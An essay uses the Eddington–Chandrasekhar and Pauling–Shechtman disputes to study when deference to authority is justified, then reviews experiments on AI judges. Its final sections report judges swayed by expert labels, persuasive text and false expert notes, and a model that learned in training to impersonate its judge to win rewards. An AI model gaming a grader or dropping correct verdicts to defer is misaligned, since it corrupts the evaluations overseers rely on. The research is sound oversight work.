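After the Perth congress the International Union of Crystallography set up a committee on non-periodic structures. The Union's old definition required the atoms of a crystal to form a regularly ordered, repeating pattern in three dimensions. In 1992 the Union redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning a solid whose diffraction pattern is made mainly of separate, sharp spots. It called a crystal aperiodic if three-dimensional periodicity "can be considered to be absent".

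The new definition identifies crystals by their diffraction patterns instead of by how their atoms are arranged, so it leaves room for kinds of order that nobody has found yet. It also made quasicrystals a kind of crystal, which is why Shechtman dislikes the prefix "quasi". It did not settle whether Pauling's theory was right, because twinned cubic crystals would also produce sharp spots and would count as crystals under either definition. But Pauling was still objecting when the Union adopted it, and the Union would have had little reason to add a category for aperiodic crystals if its members had still taken his theory seriously.

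In 2009, after Steinhardt had searched for about eight years, he and his colleagues reported a natural quasicrystal in a rock from the Koryak region of eastern Russia. Its formula is Al₆₃Cu₂₄Fe₁₃, almost the same as Al₆₅Cu₂₀Fe₁₅, the stable alloy that Tsai's group had made in 1987. Steinhardt told Howes that geologists strongly doubted that the material was natural, so he spent the next three years trying to prove it was. By 2011 he thought the rock had come from a meteorite. (Mihai wrongly dates the first natural quasicrystal to 2018.) The argument with Pauling was long over by 2009, and the discovery mattered more for the question of whether quasicrystals can form outside a laboratory.

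When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Shechtman the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2011, it said he had had to fight "a fierce battle against established science". Shechtman attributes the 27 years between his paper and the prize to the controversy, compared with 11 years for fullerenes, the ball-shaped carbon molecules discovered in 1985, and one year for high-temperature superconductors. But Pauling had been dead for 17 of those 27 years, and the field had accepted quasicrystals for about 20. Lidin suggested another reason when he said that the chemistry prize often rewards practical discoveries. Quasicrystals have had only modest uses, such as strengthening steel for razor blades. Howes adds that the public was more interested in the human story than in quasicrystals, which probably explains why so many reports of the "quasi-scientists" remark date from autumn 2011.

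### Are quasicrystals the most stable arrangement?

Much of the early scepticism rested on a sensible argument about energy. As Physics Today explains it, some small arrangement of atoms must have the lowest possible energy, and a whole solid reaches its lowest energy by repeating that arrangement, which makes it periodic. The argument fails if the best small arrangement cannot fill space, as icosahedra cannot, because the atoms then cannot all be arranged that way. It was still unclear whether the lowest-energy structure would then be a quasicrystal or an ordinary crystal with a large repeating unit, like the ones Pauling proposed.

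Onoda's tiling rules had shown that local rules can in principle produce long-range order, but not that atoms behave this way. Mihalkovič and Widom (2019), in *Spontaneous formation of thermodynamically stable Al–Cu–Fe icosahedral quasicrystal from realistic atomistic simulations*, simulated a cooling melt of aluminium, copper and iron using forces between pairs of atoms, fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations. Icosahedral quasicrystals formed spontaneously. The energetically favoured distances between atoms matched those in overlapping icosahedral clusters, so short-range forces were enough to produce long-range order in the simulation.

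That left the question of what makes a quasicrystal stable. A solid can be stable because its bonds have the lowest possible energy, or because its atoms can be arranged or vibrate in many ways, which physicists call high entropy. Entropy matters more at higher temperatures. If quasicrystals depended on it, a periodic crystal, or a mixture of several, would be more stable at absolute zero, and the old argument about energy would be correct there.

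Density functional theory, the usual quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of a solid, could not settle this directly. It relies on a pattern that repeats for ever, which a quasicrystal does not have (University of Michigan, *First quantum mechanical model of quasicrystals reveals why they exist*, 2025). Wenhao Sun, Woohyeon Baek and their colleagues at Michigan got round the problem by calculating the energies of separate clusters of increasing size. They took the positions of the atoms from X-ray measurements of two alloys, ytterbium–cadmium and scandium–zinc, whose atoms form thirty-sided clusters (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

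A cluster has a surface, which raises its energy, but the surface matters less as the cluster grows. In a cluster of N atoms, the number at the surface is proportional to N^(2/3), so the energy per atom is approximately

E/N = a + b/N^(1/3),

where a is the energy per atom deep inside an endless solid and b measures the cost of the surface. A cluster with eight times as many atoms has half the surface cost per atom. Doubling its energy per atom and subtracting that of the smaller cluster therefore cancels b and leaves a. In practice, the team fitted a line through clusters of several sizes. They could then compare a with the energies of the periodic crystals that the same elements form.

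For both alloys, the quasicrystal had the lowest calculated energy, so energy alone can make a quasicrystal the most stable arrangement of its atoms, even at absolute zero. The calculation covered only two of more than a hundred known quasicrystals, and others may still depend on entropy for their stability. The result also does not apply to Shechtman's aluminium–manganese alloy, which turns into an ordinary crystal when heated. The sceptics were right that its atoms have a more stable periodic arrangement, but that did not make his alloy periodic, just as diamond is not graphite even though graphite is the more stable form of carbon.

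## What the two cases share and when authority is good evidence

Many of the differences between the two disputes arose because Chandrasekhar had made a calculation and Shechtman had made an observation. Checking Chandrasekhar's calculation took only pencil and paper, but the checker had to know the physics. Any laboratory with the right alloy and an electron microscope could repeat Shechtman's observation, and people who could not follow the theory could still see whether the same pattern appeared.

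| | Eddington and the limiting mass | Pauling and quasicrystals |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A calculation: no white dwarf can exceed about 1.4 solar masses | An observation: an alloy has sharp diffraction spots and icosahedral symmetry |
| Objection | A conceptual error in the pressure formula | A rival explanation: twinned cubic crystals with large units |
| Opponent's standing in the exact field | Leading authority on stars, but not on the quantum theory of electrons | Leading authority on the structure of molecules and crystals, but not on electron microscopy |
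| Stake in the outcome | His belief that every star can come to rest; by 1939, his whole fundamental theory | The rule that ordered solids are periodic; from 1985, his own published models |
| Decisive test | None by observation for decades | Yes, from 1987, with larger grains and stable alloys |
| Who could check | Physicists who knew relativistic quantum theory | Many laboratories, with several methods |
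| Could the target reply? | Not when Eddington attacked him at the 1935 meetings, but in print within months | Yes, in the same journals and in person |
| Time to acceptance | Almost none for physicists who looked into it; about six years at most for specialists in white dwarfs | About three years for most crystallographers; longer for some chemists |

Pauling's kind of objection was easier to answer than Eddington's. Pauling offered a rival explanation, so he had to specify the alloy's structure, including the size of its repeating unit and the number of atoms in it, and his critics could test each version. Eddington claimed to have found a conceptual error. He had a formula of his own, but nobody in the 1930s could measure white dwarfs well enough to rule it out. Møller and Chandrasekhar admitted they could not follow his reasoning, which made his objection hard to refute publicly.

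Shechtman could also answer Pauling, while the astronomers in London and Paris heard only Eddington's side of the argument about the formula. One-sided advice can be of little use even when it comes from an expert. In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges were right 51.25% of the time before hearing a single expert argue for one answer and 48.75% of the time afterwards.

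### Astronomers judging quantum physics

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" if answering it requires evidence or skills from more than one field. What happens to a heavy white dwarf is such a question, because the answer depends on both the structure of stars and the quantum theory of fast electrons. Eddington was the leading expert on the structure of stars, but he disputed only Chandrasekhar's treatment of the electrons. Knowing about stars does not help anyone determine whether the pressure of a cold, dense gas follows the 4/3 law, because the question is the same for a gas in a box as for a gas in a star.

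The astronomers in the audience were judging a point of quantum physics, which, according to MacTutor, is why Chandrasekhar turned to physicists for help. They had good reason to respect Eddington, but he had earned that respect through his work on the part of the question that was not in dispute.

Ballantyne calls judging matters outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing", and he considers how an expert might justify it. One possible justification is that evidence from the expert's own field is conclusive. Eddington argued roughly this way in his Harvard lecture, where he took the behaviour of the stars as sufficient proof. Ballantyne replies that someone who believes this needs to explain why the discussion continues.

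Pauling was closer to his own field when he opposed quasicrystals, because he knew the structure of alloys well. Ballantyne uses him as an example of a trespasser, but for his claims that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, which medical researchers tested and rejected. With quasicrystals, Pauling could reasonably have said that his skills carried over to the new material, another justification Ballantyne discusses.

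Skills sometimes carry over to new problems. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which boys shot at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. Pauling's principles had similarly worked for one crystal after another. They failed for quasicrystals because they included the principle that ordered solids are periodic, which was not true of the new alloys.

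### Prestige, wit and implausibility

Accounts of both disputes tend to lump together the opponent's fame, his jokes and the strangeness of the result. Fame and wit only make the opponent seem more credible. The strangeness of a result can be evidence against it, because a claim that conflicts with well-tested knowledge is more likely to be wrong.

In the white dwarf dispute, Eddington's prestige was the main reason the audience sided with him. McCrea admitted deferring to it, and the many listeners who thought Chandrasekhar had simply miscalculated cannot have been following Eddington's actual reasons.

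In the long run, implausibility was a bigger obstacle than Eddington's prestige. Fowler and Milne doubted the limit before Eddington attacked it, and Landau refused to believe his own derivation independently of Eddington. Specialists were using the limit by 1941, while Eddington was still objecting to it. But most astronomers went on assuming that heavy stars must shed their extra mass until the 1960s, long after his death. If his prestige had been the main obstacle, specialists should have taken longer to accept the limit, which he was attacking directly. Despite his prestige, according to MacTutor, authors mostly left his objections out or put them in footnotes, apart from the physicists who rebutted him directly.

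The effect of Eddington's wit is hard to isolate because he joked whether his case was strong or weak. The best comparison is with Milne, whom he mocked in 1929 and who mocked him back. According to MacTutor, the two men and Jeans went on arguing for months, in private and at the Society's meetings. So ridicule did not silence Milne, an established scientist who could answer it. In 1935 it made Eddington's attack more memorable and more painful for Chandrasekhar, but there is no good evidence that a joke changed anyone's mind.

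Scientists seem to have resisted quasicrystals almost entirely because the idea was implausible to them, since Shechtman met the harshest resistance before Pauling had published anything on the subject. Pauling's prestige mattered later, mainly to some chemists, and there is no documented case of his wit changing a scientist's mind.

The crystallographers had better grounds for doubt than the astronomers, but most of them gave up their objection within about three years, while most astronomers kept theirs for about thirty. The crystallographers had a decisive test, which the astronomers lacked.

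### What an attack by an eminent critic is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a critic's attack should sway someone who cannot check the argument. If half of 2,000 surprising claims are right, and an able critic attacks 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, he attacks 900 wrong claims and 300 right ones. Someone who knows only that he has attacked a claim should lower their estimate of the chance that it is right from 50% to 25%.

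Now suppose somebody else independently checks the attacked claims with a test that 95% of right claims and 10% of wrong claims pass. Then 285 of the 300 right claims and 90 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so a claim that passes has a 76% chance of being right (285 out of 375). The test is stronger evidence than the attack because it better distinguishes right claims from wrong ones. A right claim is 9.5 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the test, whereas the critic is three times as likely to attack a wrong claim as a right one.

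The critic may also attack every claim that threatens a theory he wants to protect, whether the claim is right or wrong. His attack is then not evidence either way, and the chance that the claim is right stays at 50%. The check alone raises that chance to about 90%, because 950 right claims and 100 wrong ones would pass.

Eddington in 1935 was probably somewhere between these two critics. He had encouraged Stoner to work with the same formula, so he did not attack it automatically, but he was determined that every star should be able to come to rest. If a critic like this attacked 60% of right claims instead of 30%, his attack would lower the chance that the claim was right to only 40%, and a successful check would then raise it to 86%.

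Agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against the interests of the person agreeing. Milne's support for Chandrasekhar at the January meeting went against Milne's own theory, so it was much stronger evidence than his remark that evening that he felt in his bones that Eddington was right.

A check is useful only if it tests the step in dispute. Stoner and Landau had each found a mass limit, but both had assumed the pressure law that Eddington attacked, so their results could not be used to defend it. The notes by Møller and Chandrasekhar and by Peierls were useful because they tested the law itself.

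In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) uses the same kind of calculation to ask how much other people's agreement adds. Suppose a colleague also rejects a claim that the able critic has attacked. If the colleague judged claims independently and as accurately as the critic, both would reject 90 right claims and 810 wrong ones, and the chance that the claim is right would fall from 25% to 10%. But if he sided with the critic 80% of the time whether the claim was right or wrong, both would reject 240 right claims and 720 wrong ones, and the chance would still be 25%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the 300 or so astronomers in Paris had all reasoned as McCrea did, their agreement would have added nothing to Eddington's opinion.

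In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may fail when people choose whom to follow. If the astronomers trusted Eddington because each of them had tested his judgement before, their trust would be evidence to an outsider that he was reliable. In 1935, though, it would mainly have been evidence that he was reliable about stars.

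### The dismissals that people forget

Both disputes are famous because an eminent man was wrong. Scientists also dismiss many claims that are wrong, but hardly anyone tells those stories later. Two cases chosen this way cannot show how often eminent critics are mistaken.

The earlier example generously assumed that half of the surprising claims were right. Suppose instead that only 100 in 1,000 are right and that the critic attacks right and wrong claims at the same rates as before. He then attacks 810 wrong claims and 30 right ones, so more than 96% of his attacks are correct. But 30 people would have a story like Chandrasekhar's, and historians who studied only those 30 would think the critic had terrible judgement.

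In this version, one successful check raises an attacked claim's chance of being right from less than 4% to only 26%, and a second independent check raises it to 77%. So it was reasonable for the Bureau's review board, with polywater in mind, to want a careful inquiry before approving the quasicrystal paper.

Eddington was as confident and rude when he dismissed Milne in 1929 as he was in 1935, but he turned out to be right on the point about heavy stars. People rarely tell this story as a warning about prestige. With Pauling's vitamin C campaign, by contrast, the doctors were right to dismiss a winner of two Nobel prizes.

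We know that Chandrasekhar and Shechtman were right because their results were eventually accepted. If an eminent opponent had permanently kept a correct result from being accepted, nobody would know to count it. The two cases therefore cannot show how long such opposition usually delays the acceptance of a correct result. They are more useful for seeing what kind of evidence eventually corrected each mistake and who was in a position to use it.

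### How should laypeople choose between experts?

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman argues that someone who cannot judge the subject can still find evidence about the experts. He suggests looking at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications and ratings, any interests that might bias them, and their track records.

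Some of this evidence would have misled an astronomer in January 1935. Chandrasekhar had no chance to answer Eddington, so there was no exchange to judge. The audience agreed with Eddington, and his colleagues rated him more highly than Chandrasekhar, though they were rating him as an astronomer. He also had an excellent record, and Goldman thinks a person's record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. But Eddington had been right about stars and general relativity, and the dispute was about neither.

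Evidence of interests would have helped more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published cancer drug research, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Eddington had no money at stake, but he had said openly that he wanted a law of Nature to stop stars from collapsing, so even a listener who understood nothing about electrons could have noticed that he wanted a particular answer.

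Goldman also points out that a question only experts can answer now can later become one that anyone can check. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Something similar happened in 1987, when X-ray patterns let crystallographers who distrusted electron microscopes judge Shechtman's claim by their own standards. Astronomers had to wait much longer for good measurements of the companion of Sirius.

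Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's advice works when a dispute persists. A practised debater can be more persuasive than a real expert. Each side can accuse the other of bias, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members agree for good reasons or are just copying one another. Levy thinks people mostly use such evidence to extend trust they already have. He would rather give the public more accurate signals of reliability than teach laypeople to judge experts.

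Levy's description fits the white dwarf meetings well, since the astronomers trusted Eddington about electrons because they trusted him about stars. It fits the quasicrystal dispute less well, because some of the important evidence took little expertise to judge. A chemist could notice, without understanding diffraction, that researchers using several unrelated methods kept failing to find twins. Levy could fairly reply that this is why most of the field settled the question so quickly.

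People who know part of a subject have a further problem. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing that person on authority. McCrea knew enough mathematics to examine Eddington's argument, but he decided not to because Eddington was satisfied with it.

Experts, too, need to know whom to trust. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their judgements more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Eddington had many of the relevant skills, but when Dirac rejected his account of relativistic electrons in 1939, Eddington wrongly concluded that Dirac had misunderstood.

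### When deferring stopped being reasonable

In January 1935 it was reasonable for an astronomer who could not follow the physics to lean towards Eddington, because Eddington was usually right, nobody had answered him, and no observation could decide the matter. By the end of 1936 Møller, Chandrasekhar and Peierls had answered him in the Society's journal, and none of the physicists Chandrasekhar consulted saw any merit in the objection. An astronomer could still reasonably doubt that heavy stars collapse completely, since Chandrasekhar doubted it too. But it was no longer reasonable to defer to Eddington on electron pressure, and an astronomer could have found that out by writing to a physicist.

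It was also reasonable to doubt Shechtman's claim in November 1984, because twinning was the usual explanation for such patterns and X-rays had not yet confirmed the symmetry. Pauling knew a great deal about crystals, so his support for twinning a year later was a modest reason to keep an open mind. By the end of 1987 it was a poor reason, because the new alloys and the X-ray patterns from larger grains were better evidence than his opinion. By 1989 even a chemist who could not judge that evidence could have seen how much Pauling had needed to enlarge his repeating unit.

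## Whether AI judges follow credibility cues

Historians have to infer the effect of Eddington's name from letters and memories, because nobody can repeat the January 1935 meeting with an obscure speaker in his place. Researchers can test an AI judge directly by showing it the same answers twice, changing one detail that has no bearing on which answer is right, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 used versions of this method.

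### An expert's name on the answer

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, they added invented labels for who had written each text: a human expert in the field, a human, a large language model or an unknown source. They ran every pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the more impressive label.

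GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time, a shift of 18 percentage points. The shift was 7 points for human against unknown and 4 for AI against unknown. From these shifts, the team ranked the sources in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. They placed expert above human only because 18 points is larger than 7, and never compared an expert directly with an ordinary human. They also tested the expert label only on GPT-4o and only on the factual questions.

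The lower ranks also rest on small numbers, since a shift of 4 points is a net change in four pairs out of 100. The ranking is believable mainly because it was consistent. Across two judges, two kinds of text and three pairs of labels, all twelve shifts went in the expected direction, by 3 to 22 points.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to six judges, but it is not an independent replication because it has the same lead author and uses the same kinds of text. For the short stories, the judges preferred a human label over an AI label by between 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. The expert label did not have the strongest effect. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points towards factual answers dated 2025 instead of 1950. The judges also tended to favour texts attributed to old authors over those attributed to young ones, which would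 have helped Eddington, who was 52 when Chandrasekhar was 24. Labels for the author's gender, or for whether the author was black or white, made little difference.

The judges gave a brief reason for each choice, but these reasons rarely showed that they had used the source labels. In the 2025 study no reason mentioned a label, and in the 2026 study at most 2% of any judge's reasons mentioned the source. The reasons cited clarity and completeness instead. A few judges mentioned other labels more often. For example, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons on factual questions.

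Reading a judge's reasons is therefore a poor way to find out whether it deferred to a name. In 1935, too, an outsider could not have learned from the discussion that McCrea was relying on Eddington's judgement. However, the prompts asked only for a short reason, which left the judges little room to discuss a label. The judges were also choosing the better of two texts, not the true one, so the shifts show that they were inconsistent but not how often a label led them to a wrong answer.

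### An expert's approval inside a wrong answer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested AI judges on maths, where a mark can be plainly wrong. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes to up to 100 problems from each of six question sets, and 14 AI judges marked them from 0 to 5. The team then added sentences unrelated to the maths. Some appealed to authority, for example by claiming that a mathematics expert had thoroughly validated the solution. Others appealed to the judge's identity, telling it that a model designed to value logic would naturally agree with the reasoning. Pauling's remark about "quasi-scientists" appealed to identity in reverse, by implying that no real scientist would believe in quasicrystals.

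Across four of the judges and six sets of problems, the appeal to authority raised the average mark in 18 of 24 cases and the appeal to identity in 20. The effects were small. Counting only the cases where marks rose, the average increase was about 2.5% for authority and 2.3% for identity, or roughly a tenth of a mark. GPT-4o, the most resistant judge, gave lower marks to solutions with an expert's supposed approval on five of the six sets. It also gave lower marks on all six sets when the solution claimed that most people agreed with it, as most people in Paris did with Eddington.

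Even without credibility cues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these wrong solutions an average of about 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. Some may have deserved partial credit, but judges this lenient would gain more from learning to find mistakes than from learning to ignore the cues.

Cues had more effect in combination. Either appeal alone raised the marks that one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave by 0.4% to 2.5%, while the two together raised them by 4.3% to 7.8%. Eddington's audience also encountered several cues at once.

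The team told the same Qwen model to ignore persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution, which reduced the effect of some appeals but not the appeal to identity. Asking the model to reason before marking tended to make things worse, because it often used the persuasive sentence in its reasoning. These tests used one fairly small model, so they are weak evidence of how stronger judges would respond to a warning.

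### Four styles of argument in a debate

None of these judges watched a debate. In Liu and colleagues' study, 369 human judges shifted towards the side using a rhetorical trick. The team also showed the debates to six AI judges. It used their verdicts to choose debates for the human study and published every verdict, so readers can count how often each trick worked on the AI judges.

Each debate covered one of four detective stories with a known solution. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judge saw the debate but not the story. Each debater spoke three times, first setting out facts without accusing anyone, then arguing its case, then rebutting the other side. For each story, the team wrote one plain debate and 16 altered ones, applying each of four styles to each side in two variants, for a total of 68 debates across the four stories.

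In the anchoring style, the debater picked one fact from its opening and kept asking whether the other side's evidence outweighed it. Eddington argued similarly at Harvard when he judged the pressure formula by the fate it implied for heavy stars. The long style added a second reason with supporting facts, so it was not purely a credibility cue.

The jargon style restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. In the team's example, a witness's confusion about time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency". The closest historical parallel is Eddington's argument about standing waves, which few astronomers could assess, although he meant it as a real argument.

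The fallacy style used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim. Eddington's appeal to absurdity is close to another of the seven, begging the question, because he assumed the state of rest that the formula put in doubt.

An altered debate could change a judge's verdict only if the judge had sided with the other debater in the plain version. This gave each judge 32 chances to change its verdict.

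| Judge | Right verdicts on the four plain debates | Verdicts changed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 24 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the least likely to change its verdict, but it was wrong about two of the four plain debates and mostly kept those wrong verdicts too. GPT-5.4 was right about all four, then switched to the wrong answer in 23 of the 32 debates that pushed it that way. Overall, the styles moved judges to the right answer about as often (46 of 88 chances) as to the wrong one (51 of 104).

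The choice of style hardly mattered. Anchoring changed 26 of a possible 48 verdicts, length changed 25, and fallacies and jargon changed 23 each. The story mattered much more. For example, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict every time it could on two stories and never on a third. Across the 24 combinations of judge and story, all eight altered debates changed the verdict in six combinations, and none did in three. This suggests that some judges were nearly undecided on some of the plain debates, so almost any rewriting might have changed their verdicts.

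The counts overstate how well the tricks worked, because the team kept only altered debates that moved at least one AI judge toward the altered side and none away from it. If a judge changes its verdict at random after a rewrite, this rule keeps the change only when it favors the altered side. The team also had no control debates that were reworded without adding a trick. The counts are therefore best treated as upper limits.

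Another limitation, which matters more for AI debate, is that the team left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. Debate is supposed to work because the opponent does this. The experiment tested whether tricks work when nobody objects to them, which is closer to Chandrasekhar's position in January 1935 than to the scheme Irving and colleagues proposed.

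### Do people judge differently?

Liu and colleagues planned to compare their human and AI judges but dropped the comparison. The published verdicts allow a rough one. To measure the shift among people, the team took how often judges chose the first speaker's side when that side used the trick, subtracted how often they chose it when the opponent used the trick, and halved the result. The table applies the same measure to the AI judges.

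| Style | Shift among AI judges (points) | Shift among people (points) | 95% confidence interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 27 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Length | 26 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 24 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 24 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four | 25 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The AI judges shifted about three times as much as the people. Some of that gap comes from the selection, which relied on AI judges, not people, so the real gap is probably smaller and could be zero. The other five studies had no human judges, so there is no good evidence yet that people are harder to sway than AI models.

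People may be less swayed by the trick when they notice it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the team asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. People were also right more often when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than second (41%). But the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may just have been easier.

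### An ordinary, plausible explanation

Pauling's case against quasicrystals rested on both his name and a plausible explanation of the diffraction photographs. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation with 14 AI judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right.

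The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when no explanation was given, but only 29.7% when the answer came with a short, ordinary justification. The team also wrote deliberately persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, including threats. These misled the judges about as much as the ordinary justifications did, and the judges rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. Some techniques produced much more rhetorical text than others but were no more effective.

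The explanation had to be about the question. Empty text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Pauling's theory met this condition, since he fitted it to the alloy and gave the size of its repeating unit.

The judges became more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, but did not get clearly worse at telling them apart. When answers came with an ordinary explanation, the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%, and their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In a debate, each answer comes with its own explanation, so this leniency might cancel out. Cai and colleagues showed their judges one answer at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

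Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient towards wrong answers. Gemini had also been the most resistant judge in the detective debates, but explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. Knowing the answer protected judges only partly. On easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

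Prompts helped more here than in the maths study, but their effect varied between models. One of the two best prompts told judges to decide conservatively, and the other told them to answer the question themselves before judging. The conservative prompt raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

### A confident expert and a judge that can check

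McCrea could have checked Eddington's argument but chose not to. The AI judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) did check the work they were judging. They decided whether another AI system had completed a task, such as moving records into a new database or repairing software, using the full record of its work and tools for inspecting the result. The team first recorded each judge's verdict, then ran the judge again with a false note in its instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and had determined "with confidence" the opposite of the judge's original verdict.

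The note led all four judges to reverse some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks, up to 40% of them. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived in the new database, then marked the work as failed anyway. Three AI models sorted the reversals by cause. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then changed it to match the note. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three models that sorted the reversals, so these shares are less certain than the verdicts themselves.

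In a separate task, the team asked Sonnet 4.6 to list the kinds of error in a failed piece of work, and varied the note's wording. More confident wording moved the judge more. "Definitely" had the largest effect and "might" the smallest, with "likely" and "appears" in between. A claim credited to a domain expert moved the judge more than the same claim credited to another AI judge. But a note that named a source without making a claim had no more effect than neutral text of the same length.

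Eddington and Pauling were both confident. Eddington told Kuiper that there were not two theories, and Pauling put the chance that his first unit was wrong at 1 in 10,000. But a remark doesn't have to be confident to sway AI judges. One from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work still overturned roughly one in ten of their correct verdicts.

On four of the five sets, notes that condemned correct work overturned more right verdicts than notes that approved flawed work did. That is discouraging for cases like Chandrasekhar's and Shechtman's, in which an eminent critic attacked correct work. The exception was the software repair set, where Brown and colleagues suspect that a judge is harder to sway when the software has already passed its tests.

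With a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts instead of 18%. But it also corrected fewer of the wrong ones, 12% instead of 30%. Suppose a judge is right in 80 cases out of 100 and always receives a note contradicting its verdict. It would end with about 72 right verdicts without the warning (14 lost, 6 gained) and about 78 with it (4 lost, 2 gained). At these rates, the warning improves accuracy for any judge that is right more than about 58% of the time. The team wrote the warning knowing which cue they would use, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

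These results may overstate the danger in a debate, because the note was part of the judge's own instructions, which a model has some reason to trust more than a claim by one of the parties. When the team put the same note in the middle of the record of the work, its effect fell by about half. A real expert's review would also be right much more often than these notes were.

### Wit, ridicule and other untested cues

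None of the six studies included a joke or a humorous insult, which is a large gap because jokes are what people remember best about both Eddington and Pauling. The closest things they tested were flattery and threats, which are different from making an opponent look silly. A joke may also work partly because the audience laughs, and a model reading a transcript would miss that unless the transcript records the laughter, as the Royal Astronomical Society's reports did.

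The experiment would be easy to run with the detective debates. Researchers could have each side in turn make a joke mocking the other, without changing the argument, and include a version with a neutral sentence of the same length instead. They would also need to let the opponent respond.

The studies do not properly test an appeal to absurdity either. Both suspects in the detective stories are believable, whereas in 1935 the right answer sounded ridiculous and the wrong one sensible. A proper test would need questions whose true answers seem absurd to the judge. This may be the more important experiment, since implausibility held back both historical results more than wit did.

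The expert labels were also much simpler than a real reputation, because they described an anonymous expert in the relevant field. No study used a famous name, which a model would already associate with a particular record. No study used an expert from a neighbouring field either. That case would be the closest to Eddington's, and an AI judge would have to notice that the expertise did not match the question.

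Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so their study does not show whether debaters trained to win would discover such tricks on their own. Training could also produce tricks no researcher has thought to test.

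## What the rules of AI debate would change

Such tricks do emerge in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Nobody argued against the answers. Although it had no reputation to rely on, the model learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and the judge was accepting more wrong answers.

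The team then added a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. This time the impersonation did not become established, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, and did not fall away afterwards. So the format of a debate can remove some credibility cues even if the judge never notices them.

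The table lists what went wrong in the two disputes and the rules that might have helped. The argument for any untested rule is an inference from these two cases.

| What went wrong | Possible rule | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted Eddington's and Pauling's names | Hide who is speaking | Not in a debate; inference |
| Chandrasekhar could not reply at the 1935 meetings | Give both sides a turn | Yes, with human and AI judges |
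| Eddington spoke for an hour in Paris | Limit the length of speeches | Yes, in training on maths |
| Physicists could not follow Eddington's argument | Restate the other side's argument until they accept it | No; inference |
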